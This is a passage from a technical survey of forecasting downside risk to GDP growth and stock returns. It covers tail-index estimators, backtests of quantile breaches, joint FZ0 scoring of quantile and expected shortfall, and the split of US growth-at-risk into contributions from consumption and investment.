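The gain for the shortfall is smaller. One quarter ahead, the two methods have biases of similar size. One year ahead, both methods make the shortfall too severe, the 2019 method by about twice as much as the new estimator. The overly heavy Pareto tail in the exact-input calculation probably explains part of the new estimator's remaining bias.

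The new estimates of individual quantiles between 1% and 5% are close to the true values. With 500 observations and a one-year horizon, the interquartile range of the 2019 estimates excludes the true value at all five levels. At the one-quarter horizon, the 2019 method's estimate of the 99% quantile varies enormously from sample to sample.

The paper presents these designs as favourable to the 2019 method because the true distribution is a skewed t. But that method starts by fitting linear quantiles, and the true quantiles are not linear in the predictors because the scale is an exponential function of them. When Adrian, Sasaki and Wang hold the tail index constant, which removes the contradiction in their first proposition, the 2019 method improves only slightly and still does much worse than the new estimator, so most of its error must come from something other than a changing tail index.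 The new estimator also does better when the true index depends on squared predictors, which its regression omits.

All the reported forecasts are for average values of the predictors, where the most neighbouring observations are available for the kernel step. The simulations do not show how the method would perform at the predictor values seen in a financial crisis.

In the fitted equations, a one-unit rise in the financial index raises the tail index by 35% in the quarter-ahead design and by 40% in the year-ahead design, holding current growth fixed. Tails therefore become thinner as conditions tighten, the opposite of the invented example above. In these designs, the greater downside risk in bad times comes from the distribution's location, scale and skewness.

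### US growth since 1893

The longer test uses US data from 1893 to 2016. The predictors are current growth and a measure of financial stress built from historical newspapers. For each quarter from 1895 onwards, Adrian, Sasaki and Wang forecast growth over the following year using only earlier data, which gives 488 forecasts.

If the 5% and 95% quantiles are right, about 49 outcomes should fall outside them. The 2019 method left 27 outside and the new estimator left 48. The paper's text and table give opposite tails for the same counts, so it is unclear how well each method did on the downside alone. Growth became much steadier after 1945, and the new estimator's ranges narrow, but the 2019 method's ranges stay about as wide as before, and after 1970 growth almost never left them.

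This is good evidence that the new quantiles are better calibrated over the whole period, but it is weaker than 488 forecasts would suggest. Because year-ahead forecasts overlap, one recession can produce several misses. If only one quarter in four counts as independent, the 2019 method has about 7 misses where 12 would be expected, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations (own calculation). The test covers only the 5% and 95% quantiles and does not compare any shortfall or longrise with the outcomes beyond those quantiles.

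The data-driven thresholds had median values of 2.87 on the upper side and −1.73 on the lower. These are presumably distances from the median, since 2.87% is an ordinary growth rate for the US. Growth 1.73 points below its median makes for an ordinary weak year, so the Pareto curve often starts close to the centre of the distribution.

### What 17 quarters can show

The 2019 study has about 170 quarters, so with a threshold at the 10% quantile, only about 17 observations lie in each tail. Even if the index is constant and the tail is exactly Pareto, the standard error of the index is about $1/\sqrt{17}$, or 24% of its value. In the example with tight conditions, where the index is 3, raising the index by one standard error changes the shortfall from −7.3 to −5.4, and lowering it by one standard error changes the shortfall to −11.5 (own calculation).

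The effect of the predictors on the index is even harder to estimate. If the financial index has a standard deviation of 1 among those 17 quarters, the standard error of its coefficient is at least 0.24. The coefficients in the simulation designs are 0.30 and 0.34, so an estimate of that size would not differ significantly from zero. For a coefficient of 0.30 to be two standard errors from zero, we would need about 44 tail observations, or 110 years of quarterly data. The history since 1893 is long enough, but using it requires assuming that the relationship was the same in 1907 as in 2007.

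Yang (2025), in *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions and a Comparative Study*, identifies a further difficulty. If the tail index varies, the most extreme outcomes come almost entirely from the conditions in which it is lowest. The predictors then barely differ across the observations used in the regression, so their effect is hard to estimate. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, the index ranges from 1.5 to 11.5. The variance of the predictor among the most extreme 10% of outcomes is 42% of its variance in the full sample, and among the most extreme 1% it is 7%. When only the scale varies, the figures are 49% and 37%. The problem is therefore moderate at a 10% threshold, and for GDP the small number of observations matters more. Moving the threshold outwards to reduce the bias makes both problems worse.

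Simulations by Martins-Filho and colleagues also suggest that 17 observations are too few. With 1,000 returns and heavy-tailed shocks, the error in their 1% shortfall estimate drops sharply as the number of tail observations rises from 20 to 60, then falls slowly up to 160.

The kernel step relies on few observations when financial conditions are extreme. Suppose the two predictors are independent and normal, and the kernel counts quarters within half a standard deviation of the current value of each. It then counts about 25 of 170 quarters at average conditions, but only about four when the financial index is two standard deviations above its average (own calculations). If none of the four lies beyond the threshold, the estimated probability is zero and the formula places the 5% quantile at the median. A wider kernel avoids this by including quarters from calmer times, but that makes the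 crisis forecast too mild. Smaller errors in the probability matter less, because the formula raises the probability to the power $1/v$. For $v = 3$, a 30% overestimate moves the quantile only 9% further from the median.

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang prove that in large samples the error from the kernel step dominates, and their standard errors include only that error. With 17 tail observations, the noise in the tail index is at least as important, so confidence intervals from their formula are probably too narrow.

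It is also unclear whether the tail index needs to vary. Yang examines the largest daily losses of the S&P 500 over a long period and finds that they cluster around financial crises, but less tightly than a strongly varying index would imply. The pattern fits a constant index and a changing scale better, although his diagnostic is not a formal test. The new estimator already allows for this, since $p(x)$ lets the size of the tail change with conditions. If GDP growth behaves like stock returns in this respect, a forecaster could drop the predictors from the index regression and estimate one parameter instead of three from the 17 quarters.

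## Testing a shortfall forecast: from four quantiles to joint scoring

The evidence on GDP growth so far has come mostly from tests of quantiles or whole distributions, because nobody observes a shortfall. Each day or quarter supplies one outcome, which a forecaster can compare with a quantile but not with an average over a tail. A backtest, which compares past risk forecasts with outcomes, must therefore test the shortfall indirectly.

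### Counting breaches at four levels

Emmer and colleagues suggest testing the quantiles in their four-point average instead. With losses as positive numbers and $q(u)$ for the loss quantile at level $u$, that average is

$$ES_\alpha \approx \frac14\sum_{k=0}^{3} q\Big(\alpha + \frac{k}{4}(1-\alpha)\Big).$$

At the regulatory level of 97.5%, the four levels are 97.5, 98.125, 98.75 and 99.375%. For returns rather than losses, these are the quantiles at 2.5, 1.875, 1.25 and 0.625%. Emmer and colleagues consider the shortfall forecast reliable if all four quantile forecasts pass a backtest and someone also inspects the most extreme losses by hand.

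To backtest a quantile, the forecaster counts its breaches, the days on which the return fell below it. If the $\tau$-quantile forecasts are right, a breach happens with probability $\tau$ each day, whatever happened before, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

Suppose a bank forecasts standard normal returns for 250 days. The table shows the expected number of breaches if the forecast is right and if returns instead follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. The last column shows the breaches in an invented year.

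**Breaches of a normal forecast in 250 days (own calculations)**

| Level | Forecast quantile | Expected if normal | Expected if t | Invented year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −1.960 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 1.875% | −2.080 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 1.25% | −2.241 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.625% | −2.498 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5 |

The normal forecast puts the 2.5% shortfall at −2.34, far milder than the true value of −2.91. Yet the 2.5% quantile has fewer breaches than expected, because the t-distribution's extra probability lies further out. A test of that quantile alone would not detect the problem in the invented year, which has six breaches against 6.3 expected. At the deepest level, the probability of five or more breaches is only 2% if the forecast is right.

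With four separate tests, it is unclear what to conclude when one rejects the forecast. If each has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct forecast, the chance that at least one does is higher than 5%.

### One test for all the counts

Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, combine the counts. The four quantiles divide the possible returns into five cells, and every day falls into exactly one. If the forecasts are right, each of the four tail cells has a probability of 0.625% a day, or 1.56 expected days out of 250. Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares the observed numbers $O_j$ with the expected numbers $E_j$:

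$$S = \sum_{j=0}^{4} \frac{(O_j - E_j)^2}{E_j}.$$

In the invented year, the tail cells contain 0, 1, 0 and 5 days, starting from the mildest, and $S$ is 10.9. A chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom has a 2.8% probability of exceeding that, so the test rejects the forecast at the 5% level. The chi-squared approximation is poor when the expected number of days per cell is so small. Nass's 1959 correction rescales the statistic and raises the probability to about 4% (own calculations).

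The third version is a likelihood-ratio test. It converts the forecast probabilities to a normal scale and tests whether a normal curve with a different mean or standard deviation fits the counts better. It estimates only two parameters however many levels the forecaster uses, so extra levels make the test more sensitive without adding to the kinds of error it tests for.

Kratz and colleagues simulate 10,000 samples for each case. The forecaster always uses normal quantiles, and the true distribution matches the forecast's mean and variance but sometimes not its shape. The table shows how often each test rejects the forecast. In the normal rows the forecast is correct, so the rejection rate should be near 5%. In the other rows a higher rate is better.

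| True returns | Days | One count at 2.5% | One count at 1% | Nass, 4 levels | Likelihood ratio, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Normal | 1,000 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| t, five degrees of freedom | 250 | 4.1% | 17.7% | 12.8% | 21.6% |
| t, five degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 6.9% | 33.0% | 39.5% | 61.8% |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 250 | 3.6% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
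| t, three degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 9.6% | 22.3% | 54.1% | 87.7% |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 2,000 | 16.6% | 41.4% | 90.5% | 99.4% |

The count at 2.5% is nearly useless. The four-level Nass test clearly beats the one-sided count at 1% with 1,000 days or more, but is slightly worse with 250 days, the length of the official test. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, has adopted the 97.5% shortfall for capital but still relies mainly on counting breaches of the 1% quantile. Under its traffic-light scheme, up to four breaches in 250 days bring no penalty, and ten or more bring the maximum capital multiplier. Kratz and colleagues propose the same scheme for their test and recommend longer backtests.

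In these simulations, the likelihood-ratio test keeps gaining power up to 64 quantile levels, while the Nass test's power usually peaks at 8 or 16. Emmer and colleagues had expected a joint test to lose power as the number of quantiles grows.

Counting breaches ignores when they occur, even with more levels. A model that underestimates risk in turbulent months and overestimates it in calm ones can therefore still have about the right total number of breaches. In another experiment, 1,000 simulated returns come from a GARCH model with t-distributed shocks. The likelihood-ratio test rejects forecasts that use the right volatility model with normal shocks 8% of the time with one level and 71% with eight. It rejects forecasts that use the right family of shocks but a cruder volatility model about 31% of the time with either one or eight levels.

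On S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2015, 107 daily returns fell below the 0.3125% quantile forecast by a GARCH model with normal shocks, when about 32 were expected. With t shocks, 43 did. Kratz and colleagues split the period into ten four-year blocks. For 2008 to 2011, the eight-level test rejected the t version, while a test of the count below the 1% quantile narrowly did not (p = 0.06). The t version failed in the milder part of the tail. In that block, 48 returns fell below the 2.5% quantile, against 25 expected, but only four fell below the 0.3125% quantile.

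### What happens below the deepest level

A return just below the 0.625% quantile counts the same as a 20% loss. The test therefore doesn't check the size of losses below that quantile, although they contribute 30% of the 2.5% shortfall for a normal distribution and 41% for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom (own calculations). Suppose a forecaster has the t-distribution's four quantiles exactly right, but every return below the lowest one is twice as bad as forecast. The true shortfall is then 41% more severe than the forecast, but the expected counts are unchanged.

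This is why Emmer and colleagues ask for a manual inspection of the worst 0.25% of observations, which matches the deepest level for a 99% shortfall. For a 97.5% shortfall, the unchecked region is the worst 0.625%, which contains one or two returns in a year of daily data. Adding levels makes this region smaller but cannot remove it entirely.

A forecaster whose model passes the test should still report the model's full tail average, because at the 5% tail level the average of four exact quantiles understates expected shortfall by 8% for the normal distribution and 20% for the t distribution.

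### Why shortfall cannot be scored alone

Breach counts can show that a forecast is wrong, but they do not rank two forecasts. Ranking them requires a loss function whose expected value is smallest at the truth, such as squared error for the mean or the check loss for a quantile. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a function exists. Gneiting (2011) proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that shortfall is not elicitable.

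An example in the style of the proof uses two distributions for growth. Under A, growth is −10% with probability 2.5%, −2% with probability 2.5%, and 0 otherwise. Under B, growth is −6% with probability 5% and −5% otherwise. Both have a 5% shortfall of −6%. If a fair coin toss decides which distribution applies, the worst 5% of the mixture consists of growth of −10% (probability 1.25%), −6% (2.5%) and −5% (1.25%), and averages −6.75%.

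If a correct loss function existed, −6 would have the lowest expected loss under both A and B. The expected loss under the mixture is the average of the two, so −6 would also have the lowest expected loss there. But the true shortfall of the mixture is −6.75, so no such function can exist.

A and B have different 5% quantiles, −2 and −6, which suggests scoring the quantile and the shortfall together. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) showed in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that the two are elicitable as a pair.

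The reason is easiest to see with an adjusted outcome. For a forecast quantile $v$, define

$$Z = v - \frac{1}{\pi}\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \le v\}\,(v - Y).$$

On most days $Z$ equals $v$, and on a breach day it is far lower. The average of $Z$ has slope $1 - F(v)/\pi$ in $v$, which is positive below the true $\pi$-quantile and negative above it. The average is therefore highest when $v$ is the true quantile, and the shortfall is the mean of $Z$ at that $v$.

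### The FZ0 loss

Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, pick one loss from Fissler and Ziegel's family and call it FZ0. For a forecast quantile $v$ and shortfall $e$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\pi e}\,\mathbf{1}\{Y \le v\}\,(v - Y) + \frac{v}{e} + \log(-e) - 1 \;=\; \frac{Z}{e} + \log(-e) - 1.$$

Since $e$ is negative, a higher average of $Z$ lowers the expected loss, so for any given $e$ the expected loss is smallest at the true quantile. At that quantile, the expected loss is smallest when $e$ equals the average of $Z$, which is the shortfall.

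The standard normal forecast at the 5% level has $v = -1.645$ and $e = -2.063$. If the return is −3, it lies 1.355 below the quantile, so $Z = -1.645 - 1.355/0.05 = -28.7$ and the loss is $13.93 + 0.72 - 1 = 13.66$. On any day without a breach, the loss is 0.52. A forecast with the same quantile but a shortfall of −3 has a lower loss when the return is −3, at 9.68, but a higher loss on days without a breach, at 0.65. If returns are standard normal, the average loss is 0.724 for the correct forecast and 0.786 for the other.

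Multiplying the outcome and the quantile and shortfall forecasts by ten adds $\log 10$ to the FZ0 loss, whatever the forecasts are. Differences in loss between competing forecasts therefore don't depend on the units, and turbulent days don't dominate the comparison. When the quantile and shortfall are both negative, FZ0 is the only one of Fissler and Ziegel's losses whose differences are unit-free, apart from constants that don't affect how forecasts rank.

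A loss function that ranks forecasts correctly in theory can need many years of data to do so in practice. Suppose two forecasters both know the true 5% quantile, but one reports the true shortfall and the other reports the four-quantile average. For normal returns, the average difference in their FZ0 losses would reach two standard errors only after about 3,800 days, or 15 years. For the t-distribution, the four-quantile average is much further off, but the losses are also much noisier, so the time needed is nearly the same (own calculations).

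### When the shortfall forecast is not negative

The logarithm in FZ0 is defined only when the shortfall forecast is negative. This is harmless for daily stock returns but not for GDP growth. The skewed t-curve for the second quarter of 2006 had a 5% shortfall of 0.2%, which FZ0 cannot score. Shortfall forecasts slightly below zero also cause problems, because dividing by a number near zero makes the loss very large after a breach. A positive quantile forecast does not harm the ranking as long as the shortfall forecast is negative.

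Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, use losses that accept any sign. One of them is

$$L = \rho_\pi(Y - v) + G(e)\,(e - Z) - \log(1 + \exp(e)), \qquad G(e) = \frac{\exp(e)}{1+\exp(e)},$$

where $\rho_\pi$ is the check loss. The two curves for 2006 show how it works. With free degrees of freedom, the quantile and shortfall were 0.8 and 0.2; with two degrees of freedom they were 0.7 and −2.3. If growth had turned out at 2.5%, the losses would be −1.04 and −0.28, so the milder forecast wins (only differences matter, so negative losses are fine). If growth had been −4%, the losses would be 56.2 and 12.7. One such quarter would outweigh more than 50 quiet ones.

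This loss depends on the units of growth. The weight $G(e)$ is 0.55 at a shortfall of 0.2 but 0.00002 at −10.6, the 2008 value, so the loss hardly distinguishes one severe forecast from another. Dividing growth and its forecasts by, say, 5 before scoring reduces the problem. Another option is to subtract a fixed number above every shortfall forecast, such as 10, from growth and all the forecasts, and then use FZ0. The shift moves the quantile and the shortfall equally, so the correct pair still has the lowest expected loss. But when two competing forecasts are both somewhat wrong, as they always are, their ranking can depend on the scale or shift. It is best to choose the scale or shift before looking at the outcomes, and to distrust a ranking that reverses under another reasonable choice.

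To score a longrise, the forecaster replaces the outcome, the quantile and the shortfall with $-Y$, $-Q(1-\pi)$ and $-LR(\pi)$. For the 2008 curve, with a 95% quantile of 5.0 and a longrise of 7.3, FZ0 takes $v = -5.0$ and $e = -7.3$. The loss would be 12.6 if growth were 9%, and 1.7 for any growth below 5%. FZ0 now requires a *positive* longrise, a condition that growth forecasts rarely violate. The breach counts also work for longrise, using days above the 97.5, 98.125, 98.75 and 99.375% quantiles.

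### Models that minimise the loss directly

A forecaster can also use a loss that ranks forecasts to estimate a model, which removes the need for a quantile grid, an averaging rule or tail extrapolation. In *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework*, Dimitriadis and Bayer (2017) model the quantile as $x'\beta$ and the shortfall as $x'\theta$, and estimate $\beta$ and $\theta$ together by minimising a joint loss.

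Patton and colleagues build models in which risk changes daily. In the simplest, one variable $\kappa_t$ drives both measures:

$$v_t = a\,\exp(\kappa_t), \qquad e_t = b\,\exp(\kappa_t), \qquad b < a < 0.$$

The variable moves each day in the direction that would have reduced the FZ0 loss. The size of the return matters only on breach days. On other days, risk drifts back towards its average.

Taylor (2019) keeps the CAViaR equation for the quantile and models the shortfall as either a multiple of the quantile or the quantile minus a gap. Taylor estimates the model by maximising an asymmetric Laplace likelihood. *Encompassing Tests for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall Multi-Step Forecasts* (2020) notes that this amounts to minimising FZ0 when returns have a mean of zero.

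These losses are not convex, so an optimiser can stop at a local minimum. Cai, Tan and He (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for the Joint Autoregressive Quantile-Expected Shortfall Model*, avoid the joint minimisation by first fitting the quantile with the check loss, then computing $Z$ for every day and fitting the shortfall to it by least squares. The second step is not very sensitive to errors in the first. For the standard normal, using −1.5 instead of −1.645 as the 5% quantile moves the average of $Z$ only from −2.063 to −2.086. The more obvious second step, which Emmer and colleagues describe, is to average the outcomes below the estimated quantile, which would give −1.939 with the same error (own calculations). Cai and colleagues also give the shortfall its own equation instead of making it a fixed multiple of the quantile, because the shortfall can respond to past returns that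 leave the quantile unchanged.

The evidence that direct fitting forecasts better is mixed. Patton and colleagues estimate their models on 1990s data for four stock indices and test them on the next 17 years. At the 5% level, the one-variable model has the lowest FZ0 loss for the two US indices, and a hybrid that also reacts to squared returns has the lowest for the Japanese and British ones. For the S&P 500, the one-variable model's lead over GARCH models with skewed t or empirical shocks is not significant. At 1% and 2.5%, the best model is an ordinary GARCH equation fitted by minimising FZ0. Breaches are rare at those levels, so a model that learns only from them learns slowly.

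In their simulations, when the volatility equation is right, fitting it by FZ0, which uses only the tail, makes the average forecast error about 30% larger than ordinary GARCH estimation does for normal shocks, and 16% larger for skewed t shocks.

Storti and Wang give the best direct comparison with grid-based estimates. Over the 2,000 days, Taylor's multiplier model had the lowest average loss, followed by his version with a gap. Both beat every weighted grid, though by small margins. Liu and Luger, however, rank their averaged quantiles ahead of the jointly fitted models.

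### Testing against a rival

Fissler and colleagues argue that regulators should use joint losses to compare a bank's model with a standard one, instead of testing whether the bank's model is correct. In their simulation, the average return changes every day. One forecaster knows each day's average, and the other knows only the long-run distribution, which is wider than the distribution on any given day. The second forecaster's quantiles have the right breach rate, so traditional backtests tend to accept them even though the first forecaster's are much better.

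In simulations of 250 days with the informed forecaster as the bank, the comparison at the 2.5% level clearly favoured the bank in 87% of cases and was inconclusive in the other 13%. How to treat inconclusive cases is a policy choice. The regulator can accept the bank's model unless it is significantly worse than the standard, or can put the burden of proof on the bank by accepting the model only if it is significantly better.

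### Five quarters against 250 days

The growth forecasts from 1993 to 2015 cover 92 quarters, of which 4.6 should fall in a 5% tail. Twenty years of daily returns cover about 5,000 days, of which about 250 should.

With 92 independent quarters, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects a 5% quantile forecast after nine or more breaches. If the true breach rate were 10%, the test would reject the forecast only 58% of the time. With 5,000 days, it would almost always reject it.

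The shortfall is even harder to test. A simple test compares the average of the tail outcomes with the forecast shortfall. The table gives the standard error of that average as a share of the shortfall, assuming the quantile is exactly right.

**Standard error of the average tail outcome, relative to the 5% shortfall (own calculations)**

| True distribution | 92 quarters (4.6 tail outcomes) | 20 years of days (250 tail outcomes) |
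|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 1% |
| t, three degrees of freedom | 30% | 4% |

These figures assume independent observations, which flatters both columns, because year-ahead growth forecasts overlap and bad days on the stock market cluster in crises.

For 2008, a normal tail and a t tail drawn through the same two fitted quantiles gave shortfalls of −8.3 and −10.4, a difference of about 20%. If growth has heavy tails, that difference is less than one standard error with 92 quarters of data. A test on daily returns could distinguish two forecasts that far apart.

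## Shortfall in economic monitoring: which parts of US GDP carry the risk

A shortfall forecast for GDP growth measures how severe a bad quarter would be on average. A policymaker may also want to know whether households, firms or foreign trade would account for the fall. *Growth-at-Risk is Investment-at-Risk* (Amburgey and McCracken, 2025) splits the 5% shortfall of US growth into contributions from consumption, investment, government spending and net exports.

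### Why a shortfall splits into parts

GDP growth is approximately the sum of the growth rates $g_w$ of its components, each multiplied by the component's share $s_w$ of GDP. Let $A$ be the event that GDP growth lands in its worst 5%. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$SF_{GDP}(5\%) = E\Big[\sum_w s_w\,g_w \,\Big|\, A\Big] = \sum_w s_w\,E[g_w \mid A].$$

$E[g_w \mid A]$ is the component's marginal expected shortfall, and multiplying it by the share gives its component expected shortfall. Both measures come from finance, where researchers use them to estimate how much each bank adds to the risk of the whole system.

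Each component's contribution is conditional on a bad quarter for GDP, whether or not the quarter is bad for that component. Quantiles do not split this way, because consumption and investment do not always have their worst quarters together. The 5% quantile of GDP growth is therefore not the weighted sum of the components' 5% quantiles.

### Forecasts from the data of the time

Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first release, and the out-of-sample test in *Vulnerable Growth* used revised figures. Amburgey and McCracken used the figures a forecaster would have had on each date, from data releases between January 1988 and October 2023. For the NFCI before May 2011, they used their own reconstructions of what the index would have shown.

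Each forecast dates from the start of the second month of a quarter. The "one-quarter-ahead" forecast of 1 May 1988 is for the second quarter of 1988, which was already a month old. The estimation sample starts in 1973 and grows with each forecast, and the last target quarter is the fourth quarter of 2019.

For every component, the predictors are the latest GDP growth rate and the NFCI. Amburgey and McCracken test whether the NFCI helps by comparing the check loss with and without it. The table shows the percentage change in the loss from adding the NFCI, so a negative number is an improvement.

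| Outcome | 5% quantile, one quarter | 5% quantile, four quarters | 95% quantile, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −46% | −46% | 3% |
| Consumption | −17% | −30% | 1% |
| Investment | −33% | −34% | −3% |
| Government spending | 3% | −10% | 7% |
| Net exports | −7% | −15% | −10% |

At the 5% level, the gains for GDP and investment are large and statistically significant at both horizons. The 30% gain for consumption at four quarters is not significant. The one-quarter test covers 127 quarters, and only about six should fall below a correct 5% quantile, so the 2008 crisis probably accounts for much of the improvement.

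### From quantiles to component averages

For GDP and each component, Amburgey and McCracken fit quantiles at 19 levels from 5% to 95%. They turn these into a distribution with Mitchell and colleagues' method, which spreads probability evenly between neighboring quantiles and adds normal tails, and then smooth the simulated values slightly. The 5% shortfall therefore depends almost entirely on the fitted 5% and 10% quantiles. The first forecasts use about 60 quarters, so at most three observations lie below the fitted 5% quantile.

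These distributions describe each variable separately. To find out what investment does when GDP is in its tail, the forecaster also needs to know how the two move together. A copula supplies this. It is a joint distribution for the probability levels at which two outcomes land within their own distributions. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a pair of values from a two-variable t-distribution with correlation $\rho$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom.
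2. Convert each value to its probability level, for example 3% for GDP and 8% for investment.
3. Look up these levels in the forecast distributions, which gives a growth rate for each.
4. Keep the draws in which GDP growth is below its 5% quantile, and average the component's growth over them.

At one quarter ahead, the estimated correlations with GDP are 0.82 for investment, 0.61 for consumption, 0.28 for government spending and −0.20 for net exports. Under a normal copula with these correlations, when GDP is in its worst 5% of quarters, investment would typically be near its 5% quantile, consumption near its 10% quantile and government spending near its 28% quantile (own calculations).

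Amburgey and McCracken prefer the t copula because it allows extreme outcomes to occur together more often. The degrees of freedom $\nu$ control how often, but the estimates of $\nu$ are unstable. For investment, $\nu$ falls from 14.1 at one quarter to 2.5 at four quarters. When GDP is very far into its tail, the implied chance that investment is equally far into its own tail is 23% at one quarter and 61% at four (own calculations). For consumption, $\nu$ rises from 2.4 to 9.4. Nothing obvious in the economy explains these opposite movements, so they probably reflect noise.

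The copula parameters also come from the full sample, so this part of the forecast uses data from after the forecast date. Re-estimating them at each date leaves the main results largely unchanged.

### Investment before three recessions

The table shows the average annualised growth of investment and consumption that the method forecasts for the worst 5% of GDP outcomes, in the run-up to three recessions.

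| Recession | Investment, one quarter | Investment, four quarters | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | −35% | −15% | positive |
| 2001 | −25% | −13% | positive |
| 2008 | −70% | −30% | about −7% at both horizons |

An annualised fall of 70% would shrink investment by about a quarter in three months. Investment is only about 15% of GDP, while consumption is about 70%, so we need to weight their growth rates by these shares before comparing them. The next table does this for the 2008 forecast at the one-quarter horizon. It sets the growth of government spending and net exports to zero, because Amburgey and McCracken find their contributions negligible, and rounds their shares so that the total is 100%.

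**How the parts add up in the 2008 forecast (own calculations from rounded figures)**

| Component | Share of GDP | Average growth when GDP is in its worst 5% | Contribution to the shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 70% | −7% | −4.9 |
| Investment | 15% | −70% | −10.5 |
| Government spending | 18% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Net exports | −3% | 0% | 0.0 |
| **GDP** | **100%** | | **−15.4** |

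Investment contributes about two thirds of the total shortfall. In the 2001 forecast, it contributes $0.15 \times (-25) = -3.75$ points, and consumption offsets some of that because its average growth is still positive.

The components do not have to add up to the shortfall calculated directly from the GDP quantiles. The average difference is 0.11 points one quarter ahead and 0.09 four quarters ahead, but its standard deviation is 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the two figures often differ by a point or more in a single forecast. A likely cause is that the method models each component separately, with its own quantiles, normal tails and copula, and does not force the components to sum to the total. Amburgey and McCracken instead attribute the gap to shares that change over time, but shares barely move within a quarter.

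### What "91% of the risk" means

Over the whole sample, investment makes up 91% of all negative contributions at the one-quarter horizon and 87% at the four-quarter horizon. Consumption makes up 7% and 13%, mostly from the Great Recession. Amburgey and McCracken conclude that growth-at-risk is, by a wide margin, investment-at-risk.

That measure counts only negative contributions. If consumption growth slows from its usual 3% to 0.5%, the slowdown lowers GDP growth by 1.75 points but counts as zero.

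A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose all growth rates are normal and their distributions never change. Amburgey and McCracken report standard deviations of 2.48 points for consumption growth and 15.31 for investment growth. Assume average growth of 3% and 4%, and use the correlations above. When GDP is in its worst 5%, average growth is then

$$3 - 2.063 \times 0.61 \times 2.48 = -0.1 \quad\text{for consumption,}\qquad 4 - 2.063 \times 0.815 \times 15.31 = -21.7 \quad\text{for investment.}$$

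After weighting, consumption contributes −0.1 points and investment −3.3 points, so investment makes up 97% of the negative total. But relative to their normal contributions, consumption is 2.2 points lower and investment 3.9 points lower, so investment accounts for 64% of the drop (own calculations).

Investment would dominate the published measure even if financial conditions had no effect. It still dominates when Amburgey and McCracken remove the NFCI from the regressions. Investment carries most of the risk, but the 91% figure understates the role of consumption. Amburgey and McCracken also caution that their split is an accounting result. The components affect one another, so a fall in investment need not be the cause of a bad quarter.

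### Finer components and the pandemic

Splitting the components further gives different results for consumption and trade. Purchases of durable goods, such as cars, regularly contribute to the shortfall around recessions. Non-durables do so only at the height of the financial crisis, when the contribution of services, otherwise positive, dips to zero. Housing and business investment both contribute to the shortfall for most of the sample. Exports and imports each fall sharply in recessions, but the two falls nearly cancel, so net exports appear to carry little risk.

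Amburgey and McCracken also test which kind of financial stress matters most, using the NFCI's three subindices for leverage (borrowing relative to assets or equity), credit and risk. They run 5% quantile regressions with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, lower the penalty step by step, and record the order in which predictors enter. Leverage always enters before credit and risk. This fits the theory of the financial accelerator, in which a fall in asset prices wipes out more of heavily indebted firms' capital and so cuts their investment more. The test uses the whole sample at once, with about ten quarters below the 5% line, and a different sample could easily change the order.

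The main results leave out the pandemic because it made the quantile regressions erratic. In a separate exercise with the coefficients held at their 2019 values, the summed shortfall falls to −16% for the third quarter of 2020 and then jumps to +6% for the fourth. Taken literally, +6% means that the economy would grow at a 6% rate on average even in the worst 5% of cases. The figure is so high because the regressions extrapolated from the previous quarter's record rebound.

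### Estimating the component averages directly

In *Regressions under Adverse Conditions*, Dimitriadis and Hoga (2023) first fit a quantile regression for total growth. They then regress each part's growth on the predictors by ordinary least squares, using only the quarters in which total growth fell below the fitted quantile. This method needs neither a quantile grid nor a copula.

Their example splits the combined growth of Germany, France and the United Kingdom, using year-on-year growth from 1995 to 2019 and a 10% tail. The table shows how much average growth in the tail falls when financial conditions tighten by one unit, and when combined growth in the previous quarter was one point lower.

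| | Weight in regional GDP | Tighter financial conditions | Weaker growth a quarter earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 43% | −0.35 | −1.35 |
| France | 29% | −0.82 | −0.32 |
| United Kingdom | 28% | −1.37 | −0.12 |
| Weighted sum of the three | | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| Region, estimated directly | | −0.66 | −0.86 |

The UK's tail growth depends mainly on financial conditions and Germany's on past growth. Dimitriadis and Hoga suggest London's financial sector and Germany's export industry as explanations.

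If the weights were constant, least squares on the same quarters would make the countries' coefficients add up exactly to the region's. Here they add up only roughly, because the weights change over time and the regional regression is also constrained so that the shortfall can't be milder than the quantile.

This simple method relies on a very small sample. About ten of the 99 quarters are in the tail, and each country's regression estimates three coefficients from them. The copula method uses every quarter to estimate how the parts of GDP move with the total, but it assumes that the relationship in ordinary quarters also holds in bad ones. A US forecaster could reasonably run both, and have more confidence in the finding that investment dominates if the direct regressions agree.

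### What institutions publish

The International Monetary Fund's headline measure of financial stability risk, growth-at-risk, is a quantile. Adrian, Liang and colleagues, in *The Term Structure of Growth at Risk*, define it as the 5% quantile of future GDP growth and estimate it with quantile regressions on a panel of countries. In the October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report*, IMF staff judged that risks to financial stability were still elevated on this measure and only modestly lower than in April. Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt* reports a 5% chance that global growth one year ahead would be below 0.5%, apparently from the same edition. That estimate predates the war that is the subject of the IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*.

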